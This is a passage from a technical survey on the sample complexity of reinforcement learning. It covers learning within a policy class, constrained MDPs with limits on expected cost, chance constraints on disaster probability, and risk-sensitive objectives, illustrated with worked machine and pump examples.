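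An operator who has chosen plausible features usually cannot confirm any of these assumptions. Jia and colleagues write that such assumptions rarely hold in practice, and they cite earlier work in which the guarantees fail under even small deviations.

### Learning within a class of policies

Instead of assuming something about the values, the operator can restrict the learner to a fixed class of policies Π and ask only for a policy within ε of the best in the class. Each run starts from a given state or distribution of states and lasts H steps, with a total reward between 0 and 1.

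*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) describes the trajectory tree, the method that makes this possible. It resembles the tree in sparse sampling, but the simulator draws only one next state for each action. Following a policy through the tree gives a single path, and the total reward along that path is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. The learner grows many independent trees, averages the estimates for each policy, and returns the policy with the highest average.

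The learner uses the same trees to evaluate every policy in the class. On the order of log(|Π|/δ)/ε² trees are enough, so with δ = 0.05, going from a thousand policies to a million increases the number of trees by only about 70 percent. The size of each tree matters more. It is on the order of A^H if the tree contains every sequence of actions, but the learner can leave out any branch that no policy in the class would follow.

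Jia and colleagues quantify this saving with the spanning capacity of the policy class Π. The spanning capacity is the largest number of state-action pairs that at least one policy in Π reaches at a given step, taken over all steps and all problems with deterministic outcomes. It is at most the smallest of A^H, SA and |Π|.

Suppose a machine runs for 50 steps, and at each step the operator can either let it run or service it. Consider the policies that service the machine in exactly one state. If there are a million states, there are a million such policies. But if outcomes are deterministic, never servicing the machine leads along a single path of 50 states. Each policy either stays on that path or leaves it at one of the 50 states by servicing the machine, and then never services it again. At the last step, the policies therefore reach at most 51 different state-action pairs.

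| Policies in the class | Spanning capacity for 50 steps | Spanning capacity divided by ε², for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Service in exactly one state | 51 | 5,100 |
| Service in at most two states | 1,276 | 128,000 |
| Service in at most three states | 20,876 | 2.1 million |
| All policies, with no limit on the number of states | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |

For every class Π, Jia and colleagues prove that a learner with a simulator needs on the order of

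(spanning capacity)·log(1/δ)/ε²

samples in the worst case. They take the problem in which the class reaches the most pairs, and treat each of those pairs as an action in a bandit. The bound then follows from the one for the multi-armed bandit, even if the learner knows all the transitions in advance.

Trajectory trees come close to this lower bound. On the order of H·(spanning capacity)·log(|Π|/δ)/ε² samples are sufficient, which is more than the lower bound by a factor of H and a logarithm of the number of policies. Ignoring constants in both, for the class with one service and a million policies, with δ = 0.05, this is about 4.3 million samples, compared with about 15,000 for the lower bound. The trees require only a simulator that can return to states it has already produced, while the lower bound also applies to a simulator that can start from any state.

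A polynomial number of samples is therefore enough when the spanning capacity is small and the number of policies is not too large, whatever the dynamics. But if a machine needs four services during a run, none of the first three classes contains a good policy for it.

Coverability is a natural measure of how easy a problem is. Each state-action pair is assigned the highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches it. These probabilities are summed over all pairs at each step, and coverability is the largest sum over the H steps. It is small if the policies all lead to much the same states. Li proves that low coverability does not help a learner that knows only the policy class. In his example, coverability stays constant as the horizon grows, yet every such learner needs a number of samples that scales with the spanning capacity, which is exponential in the horizon. Learners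 that also have a list of candidate value functions, one of them correct, can take advantage of low coverability.

Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity no longer guarantees a manageable number of samples. The counterexample by Jia and colleagues uses an enormous number of combination locks, each with its own correct sequence of H actions. Every run starts at a random lock, and only a small share of the locks give a higher reward for the right sequence. A learner with a simulator can return to the same lock until it has solved it, but a learner without one almost never sees a lock twice, and a single attempt reveals very little. For one class of policies with a spanning capacity of about 2^(√H·log H), the learner without a simulator needs on the order of 2^H runs, up to constants in both exponents, to reach an accuracy of 2^(−√H).

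Jia and colleagues also give a condition that excludes such cases, called the sunflower property. It requires a small core of policies such that every other policy in the class behaves like some core policy until it passes through one of a few special states, which are specific to that policy. The learner can then use runs of the core policies to evaluate most of what the others do, and study the special states separately. The classes with one, two or three services have this property. If the size of the core, the number of special states per policy and the spanning capacity are all polynomial in H, the number of runs is too, apart from the logarithm of the number of policies and a factor of up to 1/ε⁴.

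## Meeting a limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. The states are again few enough to list. Both totals are discounted and measured from a given starting state or distribution of starting states.

Suppose a machine has a fast mode and a slow mode, and γ = 0.9. Fast mode earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10, and averages 3 overheated steps. Slow mode earns nothing and averages 1 overheated step. If the operator allows an average of 2, the machine can't always run in fast mode. The best policy picks each mode with probability 1/2 at every step, which earns 5 and averages exactly 2 overheated steps. The best policy may therefore have to randomize when there is a constraint, although without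 one there is always an optimal policy that doesn't.

Slow mode has the lowest expected cost, so the safety margin ζ is 2 − 1 = 1. Vaswani and colleagues instead require the total of a second reward to reach a threshold, which is equivalent. For the machine, this reward would count the steps without overheating, and its total would have to be at least 8 out of 10.

### The price of allowing no violation

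Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy's expected reward may be up to ε below that of the best policy that meets the limit, and its expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Strict feasibility allows the same shortfall in reward, but the expected cost must not exceed the limit. In both cases, the learner must return such a policy with probability at least 1 − δ.

Vaswani and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, these numbers of simulator calls are sufficient:

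- SA/((1−γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility,
- SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility.

The number of samples needed for relaxed feasibility grows at the same cubic rate as in a problem with no constraint. No algorithm can improve on that rate, because unconstrained problems are a special case in which the limit excludes no policy. For strict feasibility, a proven lower bound matches the fifth power and the factor 1/ζ².

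The strict count is (h/ζ)² times the relaxed one, where h = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. The table gives the values of both expressions per state and action for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

| Requirement | Value per state and action | Multiple of the unconstrained value |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, or a violation of up to 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| No violation, ζ = 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| No violation, ζ = 1 | 100,000 | 100 |
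| No violation, ζ = 0.1 | 10 million | 10,000 |

The largest possible margin at this horizon is 10. It requires a limit that no policy can exceed, so the multiplier falls to 1.

The multiplier depends on ζ/h, the margin per step. If the horizon grows from 10 to 100 steps and ζ stays at 1, the strict count grows by a factor of 100,000. If the margin grows in proportion, from 1 to 10, the count grows only by the usual factor of 1,000.

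When the totals are scaled to at most 1, most of these powers disappear from the formula, and the strict bound becomes SA·h/(ε²ζ²). An earlier bound by Bai and colleagues from 2021, SA·h²/(ε²ζ²), uses this same scale, so it is larger by a factor of h, even though h² looks better than the h⁵ in the unscaled bound.

Relaxed feasibility needs fewer samples partly because it can allow large violations. With ε = 1 and a limit of 2, a learner may return a policy with an expected cost of 3, so a policy that always runs the machine in fast mode would be acceptable. An operator who wants to keep the violation below 0.1 can apply the relaxed bound with an accuracy of 0.1, but this raises the count to 100,000 per state and action, the same as for no violation when ζ = 1. Tolerating a small violation saves samples only if the margin ζ is also small. With ζ = 0.1, allowing a violation of 0.1 would reduce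 the count from 10 million to 100,000.

### How a small error becomes a large loss

A learner that must not break the limit has to choose a policy that stays within it according to the learner's own cost estimates. If it overestimates the cost of slow mode, it has to use slow mode more often than necessary and loses reward. The next table also includes a version of the machine with a margin of only 0.1, where fast mode costs 2.1 and slow mode costs 1.9.

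| Margin ζ | Overestimate of slow mode's cost | Share of slow mode | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.6% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 50.3% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 52.6% | 0.26 |

With the small margin, an error of 0.1 makes slow mode appear to barely meet the limit. The learner then doesn't use fast mode at all and earns no reward.

Vaswani and colleagues use a two-action bandit of this kind to explain their result. Suppose one action's cost is ζ above the limit and the other's is ζ below it. If the learner overestimates the lower cost by a small amount e, the loss is about h·e/(4ζ).

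The loss can never be much larger than that. To make room for an error of e, a mixed policy can follow the best policy but switch to the safest one in a fraction e/ζ of all runs. The safest policy's cost is ζ below the limit, so the mixed policy's cost is at least e below it. The switch loses at most h of reward in each of those runs, or h·e/ζ on average over all runs.

To keep this loss below ε, the learner has to estimate costs to within

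e = ε(1−γ)ζ.

For the machine with ε = 1, that is 0.1 when ζ = 1 and 0.01 when ζ = 0.1. Estimating a policy's cost is the same statistical problem as estimating its reward, so the unconstrained bound applies with e in place of ε:

SA/((1−γ)³e²) = SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

Two of the five powers of the horizon therefore come from the greater accuracy that the costs require.

By the same calculation, adding a fallback that is known to be safe can reduce the number of samples needed, even if the final policy rarely uses it. For example, suppose the operator of the machine with the small margin adds an off switch with zero cost and zero reward. The lowest achievable cost drops from 1.9 to 0, and ζ rises from 0.1 to 2. The worst-case number of samples per state and action then falls by a factor of 400.

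### Tightening the limit before planning

The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues turns the constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones by putting a price on cost:

1. Call the simulator equally often for every state and action, and estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Add a tiny random amount to each reward, so that no two actions tie in the estimated problem.
3. Lower the limit by a small amount Δ.
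4. Starting with a price of 0, find the policy that maximizes reward minus price times cost in the estimated problem.
5. Raise the price if this policy's estimated cost is above the lowered limit, and reduce it if the cost is below. Round the price to a fixed grid and return to step 4.
6. After a set number of rounds, return a policy that picks one of the policies from step 4 at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout.

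All rounds use the same samples. The grid limits the number of different Lagrange multipliers, so the proof can guarantee accurate estimates of the policies for every multiplier at once. The grid adds only a logarithmic factor to the sample count.

For strict feasibility, the proof lowers the cost limit by Δ = ε(1−γ)ζ/40 (the theorem as stated has 20 instead of 40). The estimated cost may be wrong by up to 4Δ/5 and the pricing procedure may overshoot by up to Δ/5. Together these errors are at most Δ, so the true cost stays within the original limit. For the machine with ε = 1 and ζ = 1, the learner plans for a cost of 1.9975 instead of 2.

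For relaxed feasibility, the learner raises the limit by 3ε/8 instead. The best policy is then still allowed in the estimated problem even if its estimated cost is too high by that amount. The total violation is at most ε, which is the sum of the 3ε/8 increase in the limit, an estimation error of up to 3ε/8 and a pricing error of up to ε/4.

The constants are again large. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1, ζ = 1 and a total failure probability of 5 percent, the proofs require about 220 million draws per state-action pair for relaxed feasibility and 1.1 trillion for strict feasibility. Strict feasibility therefore requires about 5,000 times as many draws, rather than 100 times, mainly because its proof divides the error allowance into smaller parts.

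The strict guarantee also requires a lot of computation, about 10 trillion rounds of planning in the same example. An operator could instead give the estimated problem to a standard solver for constrained problems. But Vaswani and colleagues report that with an arbitrary solver, the number of samples proven to be enough for relaxed feasibility grows with S² instead of S.

### When the margin is unknown

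The strict algorithm needs the margin ζ to set both Δ and the highest price it considers. An operator rarely knows ζ in advance, because it depends on the cost of the safest policy.

Vaswani and colleagues estimate the margin with a separate search. The learner ignores the reward and looks for the policy with the lowest cost, first to within h, then h/2, h/4 and so on. It stops when the estimated margin is at least nine times the current accuracy. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, the search stops in the eighth round, at an accuracy of 0.08. Halving the error takes about four times as many draws, so the last round uses roughly three quarters of them.

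Ignoring constants and logarithms, the search takes SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) calls. Solving the strict learning problem takes (h/ε)² times as many, or 100 times as many when γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, so not knowing the margin does not change how fast the total number of calls grows. But if the safest policy only just meets the limit, ζ is 0 and the search never stops.

### The problem behind the lower bound

Proving the lower bound requires a class of problems in which every learner has to estimate costs this accurately. Vaswani and colleagues adapt the construction with breakable machines that Feng, Yin and Yang used for unconstrained problems.

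A binary tree of choices leads from the starting state to S + 1 gates, where S here is the number of machines with several actions. At each gate, the policy can start a machine or enter a permanent safe state. A running machine earns a reward of 1 and some safety credit per step until it breaks down permanently. The safe state earns more credit but no reward, and the total expected credit must reach a threshold b.

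A running machine's credit is below b by an amount on the order of ζ, and the safe state's credit is above b by ζ. The best policy therefore has to split its runs between a machine and the safe state.

One reference machine has a single action. In the base problem, every action of the other machines has a slightly lower chance of survival than the reference machine. In each variant, one of these actions has a slightly higher chance instead. Without the constraint, these differences would be too small to matter, since they change the expected running time by only about ε(1−γ)ζ.

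The constraint magnifies them. For example, ignore the steps in the tree and suppose that γ = 0.9, the threshold is 5, and the safe state earns a credit of 5.1.

| | Ordinary machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected running time | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| Safety credit (0.98 per running step) | 4.90 | 4.92 |
| Largest share of runs that can use the machine | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Reward | 2.50 | 2.78 |

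The better machine runs only 0.02 steps longer but raises the reward by 0.28. Its extra credit lets the policy choose it more often, and each additional run adds about 5 to the reward.

To come within ε of the best reward, a learner must therefore detect differences in running time of order e = ε(1−γ)ζ. By the same reasoning as for unconstrained problems, it needs on the order of log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³e²) draws of each of the SA actions in the base problem. The argument also covers adaptive learners.

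The policy has to do well only from the starting state, but a single good action still matters because the tree lets the best policy go straight to the machine that has that action.

The theorem holds only for γ close enough to 1 and for ε and δ below certain bounds. Vaswani and colleagues show that such bounds exist but do not give their exact values. The discount factor γ must be above 1 − 1/log S, because otherwise discounting would remove most of the reward while the policy is still in the tree. With a million machines, the effective horizon must be at least 14 steps. The multipliers for γ = 0.9 therefore describe how the requirement grows, but the theorem does not prove they are necessary for every problem at that horizon.

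### Several limits at once

Real systems usually have more than one limit, for example on heat, noise and power use. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the pricing algorithm to k limits. The number of samples it shows to be sufficient is k times the single-limit number for relaxed feasibility and k³ times for strict feasibility. With five limits, these factors are 5 and 125.

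One factor of k in the sample count comes from the grid of prices. Each limit has its own price, so the number of price combinations grows exponentially with k, and the sample count grows with the logarithm of that number. It is unclear whether any power of k is necessary. For relaxed feasibility, Buckley and colleagues cite an older bound by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues that grows only logarithmically with k, but with S² instead of S. That bound is better only when there are very many limits and few states.

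The mixing argument from the machine example is a reason to doubt that k³ is the true rate for strict feasibility. If one policy meets all k limits with a margin of ζ, switching to it in a fraction of runs creates room under every limit at once. The reward lost is then no larger than with a single limit, although this alone does not prove a better bound.

### Large systems with known features

When there are too many states to list, the learner can again try to describe them with d features. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, assume that the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear in these features. This is stronger than assuming only that the optimal action values are linear, which the previous section showed is not enough for a polynomial guarantee.

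The learner calls the simulator only for a core set of roughly d state-action pairs whose features represent all the others well. It needs on the order of d²h⁴/ε² calls for relaxed feasibility and d²h⁶/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 20 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and ζ = 1, these come to 4 million and 400 million, regardless of the number of states.

The algorithm can use any unconstrained learning method as a component. If that method and the procedure for estimating costs are both accurate to within f, then under relaxed feasibility the returned policy loses at most 4f of reward and exceeds the limit by at most 6f. Under strict feasibility, the bound on lost reward rises to 16f·h/ζ, or 160f in the example. The same magnification by h/ζ occurs in problems with listed states.

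Both counts are probably too large by a factor of h. For unconstrained problems with linear features, the necessary number of calls grows as d²h³/ε², and one known algorithm achieves this by choosing its core set according to how much the estimated values vary. Liu and colleagues explain that this method does not work for the constrained problem, because each new weight on the constraint changes the values, so the learner would need a new core set and new samples in every round. They conjecture that strict feasibility requires d²h⁵/(ε²ζ²) calls, but there is no proof yet.

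### Limits on a long-run average

For a system that runs indefinitely, the operator may want to limit the average cost per step. Then ε and ζ are also amounts per step. If the pump with a repair crew uses setting 3, it is out of order 10.7 percent of the time. An operator who allows 12 percent has a margin of 1.3 percentage points, so ζ is 0.013.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, replace the effective horizon with two other quantities:

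- H is an upper limit on the bias span, which measures how much the starting state matters. It has to hold for both reward and cost, and for every policy that does not randomize.
- B is an upper limit on the expected time until the system enters the states to which it keeps returning, again for every such policy.

For the pump with a repair crew, H is 1.8, and B is 0 because the pump keeps returning to both of its states. For the pump that fails permanently, B is about 17 steps, the expected time to failure under setting 3.

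Ignoring logarithmic factors, SA(B+H)/ε² calls are enough for relaxed feasibility and SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. The multiplier for strict feasibility is now 1/ζ², because ζ is already a margin per step. For the pump with the 12 percent limit, the multiplier is about 6,000.

The learner solves a discounted problem and tightens the limit by εζ/32. For strict feasibility, the problem's effective horizon is 128(B+H)/(εζ) steps. With B+H = 10 and ε = ζ = 0.1, that is 128,000 steps, compared with 1,600 for relaxed feasibility.

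These upper bounds require more assumptions than the discounted ones. The operator must supply valid values for B and H and a positive lower limit on the margin. Wei and colleagues also assume that, for every policy, the random variation in the discounted totals is bounded in terms of B+H. Zurek and Chen's comparable results for unconstrained problems depend on the bias span of the best policy, whereas H here must cover bad policies too.

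The lower bound of order SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²) applies only to learners that sample every state and action equally often. For adaptive learners, Wei and colleagues prove only a lower bound of order SAH/(ε²ζ²). An adaptive learner might therefore need far fewer samples than the upper bound when B is much larger than H. Both lower bounds are for a learner that succeeds with probability at least 3/4, so they do not show how the number of samples needed grows as δ shrinks.

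The next table compares the results for strict feasibility, without logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Sufficient | Necessary | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit, listed states (Vaswani and colleagues) | SAh⁵/(ε²ζ²) | SAh⁵/(ε²ζ²) | Constants and logarithms |
| k limits, listed states (Buckley and colleagues) | k³SAh⁵/(ε²ζ²) | SAh⁵/(ε²ζ²), from the case of one limit | Up to k³ |
| One limit, d linear features (Liu and colleagues) | d²h⁶/(ε²ζ²) | d²h⁵/(ε²ζ²), conjectured | h, if the conjecture holds |
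| One limit, long-run average, equal sampling (Wei and colleagues) | SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²) | SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²) | Logarithms and the extra variance condition |
| One limit, long-run average, adaptive sampling (Wei and colleagues) | SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²) | SAH/(ε²ζ²) | Up to (B+H)/H |

### What an average leaves out

The main objection to all of these guarantees is that they limit only the average cost. "No violation" means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the expected cost stays within the limit. Individual runs can still exceed it.

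At almost every price in the pricing algorithm, the best policy for the machine is either fast mode all the time or slow mode all the time. The algorithm therefore returns a policy that picks one of the two at the start of each run, with nearly equal probability. Its expected cost is within the limit of 2, but about half of the runs use fast mode throughout and have an expected cost of 3. An operator with a thousand machines might accept this, since the average cost across them will be close to the expected cost, but an operator with one machine has about an even chance of getting the policy that breaks the limit.

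An average can also hide rare, severe outcomes, as with the policy that spends a hundred steps in a dangerous state in one run out of a hundred. Tightening the limit by a small Δ does not help, because it only corrects for errors in estimating the average. An operator who cares about the probability of a disaster has to limit it directly or use a measure of risk that gives more weight to the worst runs.

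## Limiting the probability of disaster and other measures of risk

Suppose an operator wants to be sure that a finished policy causes a disaster in fewer than one run in a thousand. The simplest check is to simulate n independent runs and accept the policy only if all of them are clean. If the true probability of disaster is p or more, the chance of n clean runs is at most (1−p)^n, which is below δ once

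n ≥ log(1/δ)/p.

For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,000 runs. No other test can do much better. A perfectly safe policy always produces clean runs, while a policy with a disaster probability of 0.001 produces n clean runs in a row with probability 0.999^n. A test that accepts the safe policy 95 percent of the time therefore accepts the dangerous one with probability at least 0.95 × 0.999^n, which stays above 5 percent until n reaches 2,943.

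This number grows with 1/p, while the number needed to compare averages grows with 1/ε². The rates differ because each run provides a different amount of evidence in the two cases. The values in the table come from the change-of-measure inequality with δ = 0.05.

| True rate | Rate to rule out | Evidence per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 2,650 |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.00015 | 17,000 |
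| 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.0000052 | 510,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.0000020 | 1.3 million |

If a policy never causes a disaster, each clean run gives evidence in proportion to p, the limit on the probability of disaster. If it does cause disasters, at a rate only ρ below the limit, about 2p·log(1/δ)/ρ² runs are needed, so the number again grows as 1/ρ² and depends more on the safety margin ρ than on p.

The check also assumes that the operator chose the policy before the test. A learner that tests 1,000 policies and returns one with a clean record has to divide δ by 1,000, just as the naive bandit method divides it by the number of actions. This raises the requirement to about 9,900 runs per policy. With 100 states and three actions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ deterministic policies, so testing them one by one is infeasible.

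### Learning under a chance constraint

In a chance-constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost, and the probability that the discounted total cost of a run exceeds a threshold d must be at most some allowed level α. Lu and Yi prove that a learner needs, in the worst case, on the order of

SA·[1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²)]

simulator calls. With probability at least 2/3, the learner must return a policy that does not randomize, keeps the disaster probability at or below α, and comes within ε of the best policy whose disaster probability is at most α − ρ. The bound covers adaptive learners. Because the success probability is fixed at 2/3, it does not show how the requirement grows as δ shrinks.

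The same number of samples is enough, up to logarithmic factors, if each action can lead to only a few next states and the learner has a planner that finds the best policy among those that pass a safety test. An earlier bound by Yi, Lu and Wu (2025) grew with S² and with the fourth power of the effective horizon.

The planner is a large assumption, because Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when the operator knows all the transitions and nothing is random. Choosing which rewards to collect when each uses some of a limited resource is the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows an efficient exact method. A problem can therefore need few samples and still take too much computation to solve.

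The two terms are h·(h/ε)² and h/ρ², where h is the effective horizon. A value can be as large as h, so ε/h is the relative accuracy of the reward, while ρ is already a relative accuracy because a probability never exceeds 1. The next table gives both terms per state and action for ε = 0.5, without constants.

| γ | Margin ρ | Reward term | Safety term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
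| 0.9 | 0.001 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4 million | 1 million |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 4 million | 100 million |

### Problems without any reward

The reward term comes from survival problems like the pump. For the safety term, Lu and Yi use a family of problems in which every reward is zero. All policies then earn the same reward, so the learner only has to find a safe one.

Each state holds a machine with A actions, one of which is safe. Under the safe action, the machine keeps running with probability 1 − 1/(4h) per step. Under any other action, this probability is lower by 128ρ/h. When a machine fails, it incurs a single cost of 1, and nothing more happens. Since discounting shrinks the cost of late failures, Lu and Yi can set the threshold d so that only a failure within about the first h steps counts as a disaster.

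For γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.001, always taking the safe action leads to disaster in 22.4 percent of runs, and always taking a wrong action does so in 32.0 percent. The limit is 22.5 percent. A policy that stays within this limit can choose wrong actions in at most 1/64 of the first h steps, averaged over the machines. One can therefore read the safe action for nearly every machine from the policy, so the learner must have identified those actions. As in the bandit, it has to examine every action of every machine.

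The failure probabilities are of order 1/h and differ by order ρ/h. By the same calculation as for the pump, each draw provides about ρ²/h of evidence, so each action needs about h/ρ² draws.

The result in the table is stronger than what the proof establishes, because the factor of 128 makes the actions easier to tell apart. In the example, the failure rates are 2.5 and 3.8 percent, and telling them apart with δ = 0.05 takes about 900 draws, although h/ρ² is 10 million. The construction also requires a margin of at most 1/512.

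Another limitation is that the operator in these problems tolerates disaster in more than a fifth of runs. Repeating the calculation with rarer failures suggests a requirement of order αh/ρ² samples. For α = 0.001 and ρ = 0.0005, that is a thousandth of h/ρ². Very strict limits may therefore require far fewer samples than the general formula gives, as they did in the count of clean runs.

### Tracking the remaining budget

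Whether a run ends in disaster depends on its whole history of costs, so the current state is not enough to predict it. Lu and Yi's algorithm adds the part of the cost threshold that is still unspent, much as a traveller keeps track of the money left for a trip. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw n next states for every state and action, and record the frequencies.
2. Choose a number of steps H after which the remaining discounted cost is negligible, and subtract that remainder from the threshold d.
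3. Divide the threshold into small units. Round the starting budget down and every charge up. With γ = 0.9 and units of 0.01, a cost of 1 at step 5 is worth 0.59049, so the charge is 60 units.
4. For a given policy, work backwards from step H to find the probability of overspending from each state, with each remaining budget, at each step. For every action, use the least favourable transition probabilities that are still compatible with the recorded frequencies.
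5. Keep the policies whose calculated probability of disaster is at most α − 3ρ/4, and return the one with the highest estimated reward. If there is none, report that the problem is unresolved.

Step 4 produces the certificate. If the true transition probabilities are all compatible with the data, the certificate is at least the true probability of disaster, whichever policy the learner picks afterwards. The learner needs no separate test for each policy. A finer budget takes more computation but no more draws.

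The proof also shows why the certificate is not too pessimistic. Ignoring logarithms, each draw gives evidence of order 1/n for telling the estimated system from the real one. This adds up to H/n over a run of H steps, so the estimated and true probabilities of disaster differ by at most about √(H/n). Bringing that difference below ρ takes n = H/ρ² draws. The error in the value can be h times as large, so an accuracy of ε takes Hh²/ε² draws. Since H is the effective horizon times a logarithm, these are the two terms of the bound.

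Lu and Yi tested the method on a synthetic problem with eight decision states and γ = 0.95. In each state, a safe action earns 0.45 and leads to an accident with probability 0.002, while a risky one earns 0.72 to 0.87 and leads to an accident with probability 0.014 to 0.040. An accident counts as a disaster if it happens within the first 13 steps, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 13 percent. They repeated the experiment 150 times for each sample size, with ρ = 0.0035.

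| Draws per state and action | Runs of the algorithm that returned a policy |
|---|---|
| 500 or 1,000 | 0 of 150 |
| 2,000 | 30 of 150 |
| 5,000 or more | 150 of 150 |

Every policy returned was safe. With 8 million draws per state and action, the average reward was 4.400, compared with 4.404 for the best safe policy. The formula h/ρ² gives 1.6 million draws, but 5,000 were enough to find a safe policy, probably because always taking the safe action leads to disaster in fewer than 3 percent of runs.

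The method was compared with a learner that limits the expected cost to 0.065. By Markov's inequality, this limit also keeps the probability of a cost above 0.5 below 13 percent, but it rules out many policies that are safe enough. At the largest sample size, that learner's average reward was 3.908, 11 percent lower than the method's.

The other test used the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small model of a power grid, with a battery that the policy can charge, discharge or leave idle. The policy had to keep the chance of too much overload on the transmission lines to at most 15 percent. With 1,500 draws per state and action, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 draws it found the best safe policy in all 60. The learner with a limit on expected cost returned no policy with 10,000 draws or fewer. Even with perfect knowledge of the grid, its reward would have been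 4.455 instead of 4.464, a difference of 0.2 percent.

These results support the claim that limiting the average is a wasteful way to limit a probability, although how wasteful depends on the problem. They do not test the assumption about the planner. The synthetic problem has only 256 policies, so the program could try them all.

For policies that randomize, Lu and Yi instead propose improving a policy gradually from simulated runs and then testing the finished policy on fresh ones. The test takes 2·log(2/δ)/ρ² runs, or about 74,000 for ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, regardless of the number of states and actions. Checking one policy therefore takes far fewer runs than learning a safe one. Under further assumptions, the search is guaranteed only to come close to a point where small changes no longer help, and the policy there may be far from the best and may fail the test.

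### Why the two costs add up instead of multiplying

For a strict limit on expected cost, the sample requirement contains the product 1/(ε²ζ²). For a limit on the probability of disaster, it contains the sum of 1/ε² and 1/ρ², apart from the horizon. The two results measure success differently, so this comparison doesn't show that a limit on probability is easier to learn.

Suppose the limit is a 10 percent chance of disaster. Policy A is worth 9 and has a 9.9 percent chance of disaster, while policy B is worth 6 and has an 8 percent chance. With ρ = 0.01, Lu and Yi compare the learner only with policies whose chance of disaster is at most 9 percent. The learner can therefore satisfy the guarantee by returning B, even though B is worth 3 less than A, the best policy within the limit. Under the strict guarantee for expected cost, the learner would be compared with A.

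Because of this allowance, errors in estimating the disaster probability do not reduce the reward. As long as they are small compared with ρ, policy B passes the safety test, and the learner only has to rank the policies that pass. The same draws can be used for the test and the ranking, so the larger of the two required sample sizes is enough, and their sum is at most twice the larger.

The product returns if the learner has to compete with the best policy within the limit. Suppose policies may randomize at the start of a run, and the safest policy has a disaster probability m below the limit. Mixing in the safest policy, as under a limit on expected cost, then gains a margin of ρ at a loss of up to hρ/m in reward. Keeping this loss below ε requires ρ = εm/h, and the safety term becomes

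h/ρ² = h³/(ε²m²).

This is the rate for strict limits on expected cost, with the margin ζ written as a fraction of the horizon. The calculation is rough because Lu and Yi's theorem does not cover randomized policies. They also warn that the safety terms of the two kinds of bound are not directly comparable.

### Objectives that give more weight to bad outcomes

A limit on the probability of disaster counts an outcome just past the threshold the same as a catastrophe. An operator who wants worse outcomes to count for more can replace the expected value in the objective with a measure of risk.

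Many of these measures have a common form, the optimized certainty equivalent. For a random total X and a utility function u, it is the largest value over all numbers η of

η + E[u(X − η)].

The operator picks a guaranteed amount η and values the uncertain remainder with a function u. This function never decreases and has a slope of 1 at zero (or a kink there, with slopes on either side of 1). It is also concave, so a loss hurts at least as much as an equal gain helps. The table shows five such measures for a gamble that yields 10 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise.

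| Measure | Utility u(t) | Resulting formula | Value of the gamble | Penalty for a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | t | E[X] | 9.9 | 10 |
| Mean-variance | t − t²/2 up to t = 1, then 1/2 | E[X] − Var(X)/2 | 9.4 | 60 |
| Conditional value at risk, τ = 0.05 | t/τ for losses, 0 for gains | Average of the worst 5 percent | 8.0 | 200 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | (1 − e^(−βt))/β | −(1/β)·log E[e^(−βX)] | 4.6 | 22,025 |
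| Worst case | −∞ for losses, 0 for gains | Lowest possible outcome | 0 | Infinite |

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study learners that apply such a measure recursively. The value of a state is the immediate utility plus γ times the measure, rather than the expectation, of the next state's value. This keeps the step-by-step structure that planning relies on. Applying the measure once to the total utility of a whole run is a different criterion. It can allow visits to dangerous states and usually lacks this structure.

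For the plug-in approach, on the order of SA·h⁴·u(−h)²/ε² draws are provably sufficient, ignoring logarithms. This bound depends on u(−h), the penalty for the largest possible loss, which is listed in the last column of the table. The bound is not tight because the proof has to cover every measure at once. For the expected value, it grows as h⁶, although h³ is enough.

### Entropic risk and the exponential of the horizon

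The parameter β of entropic risk sets the degree of caution, and the measure approaches the expected value as β approaches 0. In Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, the necessary number of draws is of the order

SA·e^(βh)/(ε²β²).

Estimating the value of every action takes at most SA·h²·e^(2βh)/(ε²β²) draws, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Returning an ε-optimal policy takes up to h² times as many. The next table gives these expressions per state-action pair for β = 0.1 and ε = 1.

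| Effective horizon | Necessary | Sufficient for the action values | Expected value only |
|---|---|---|---|
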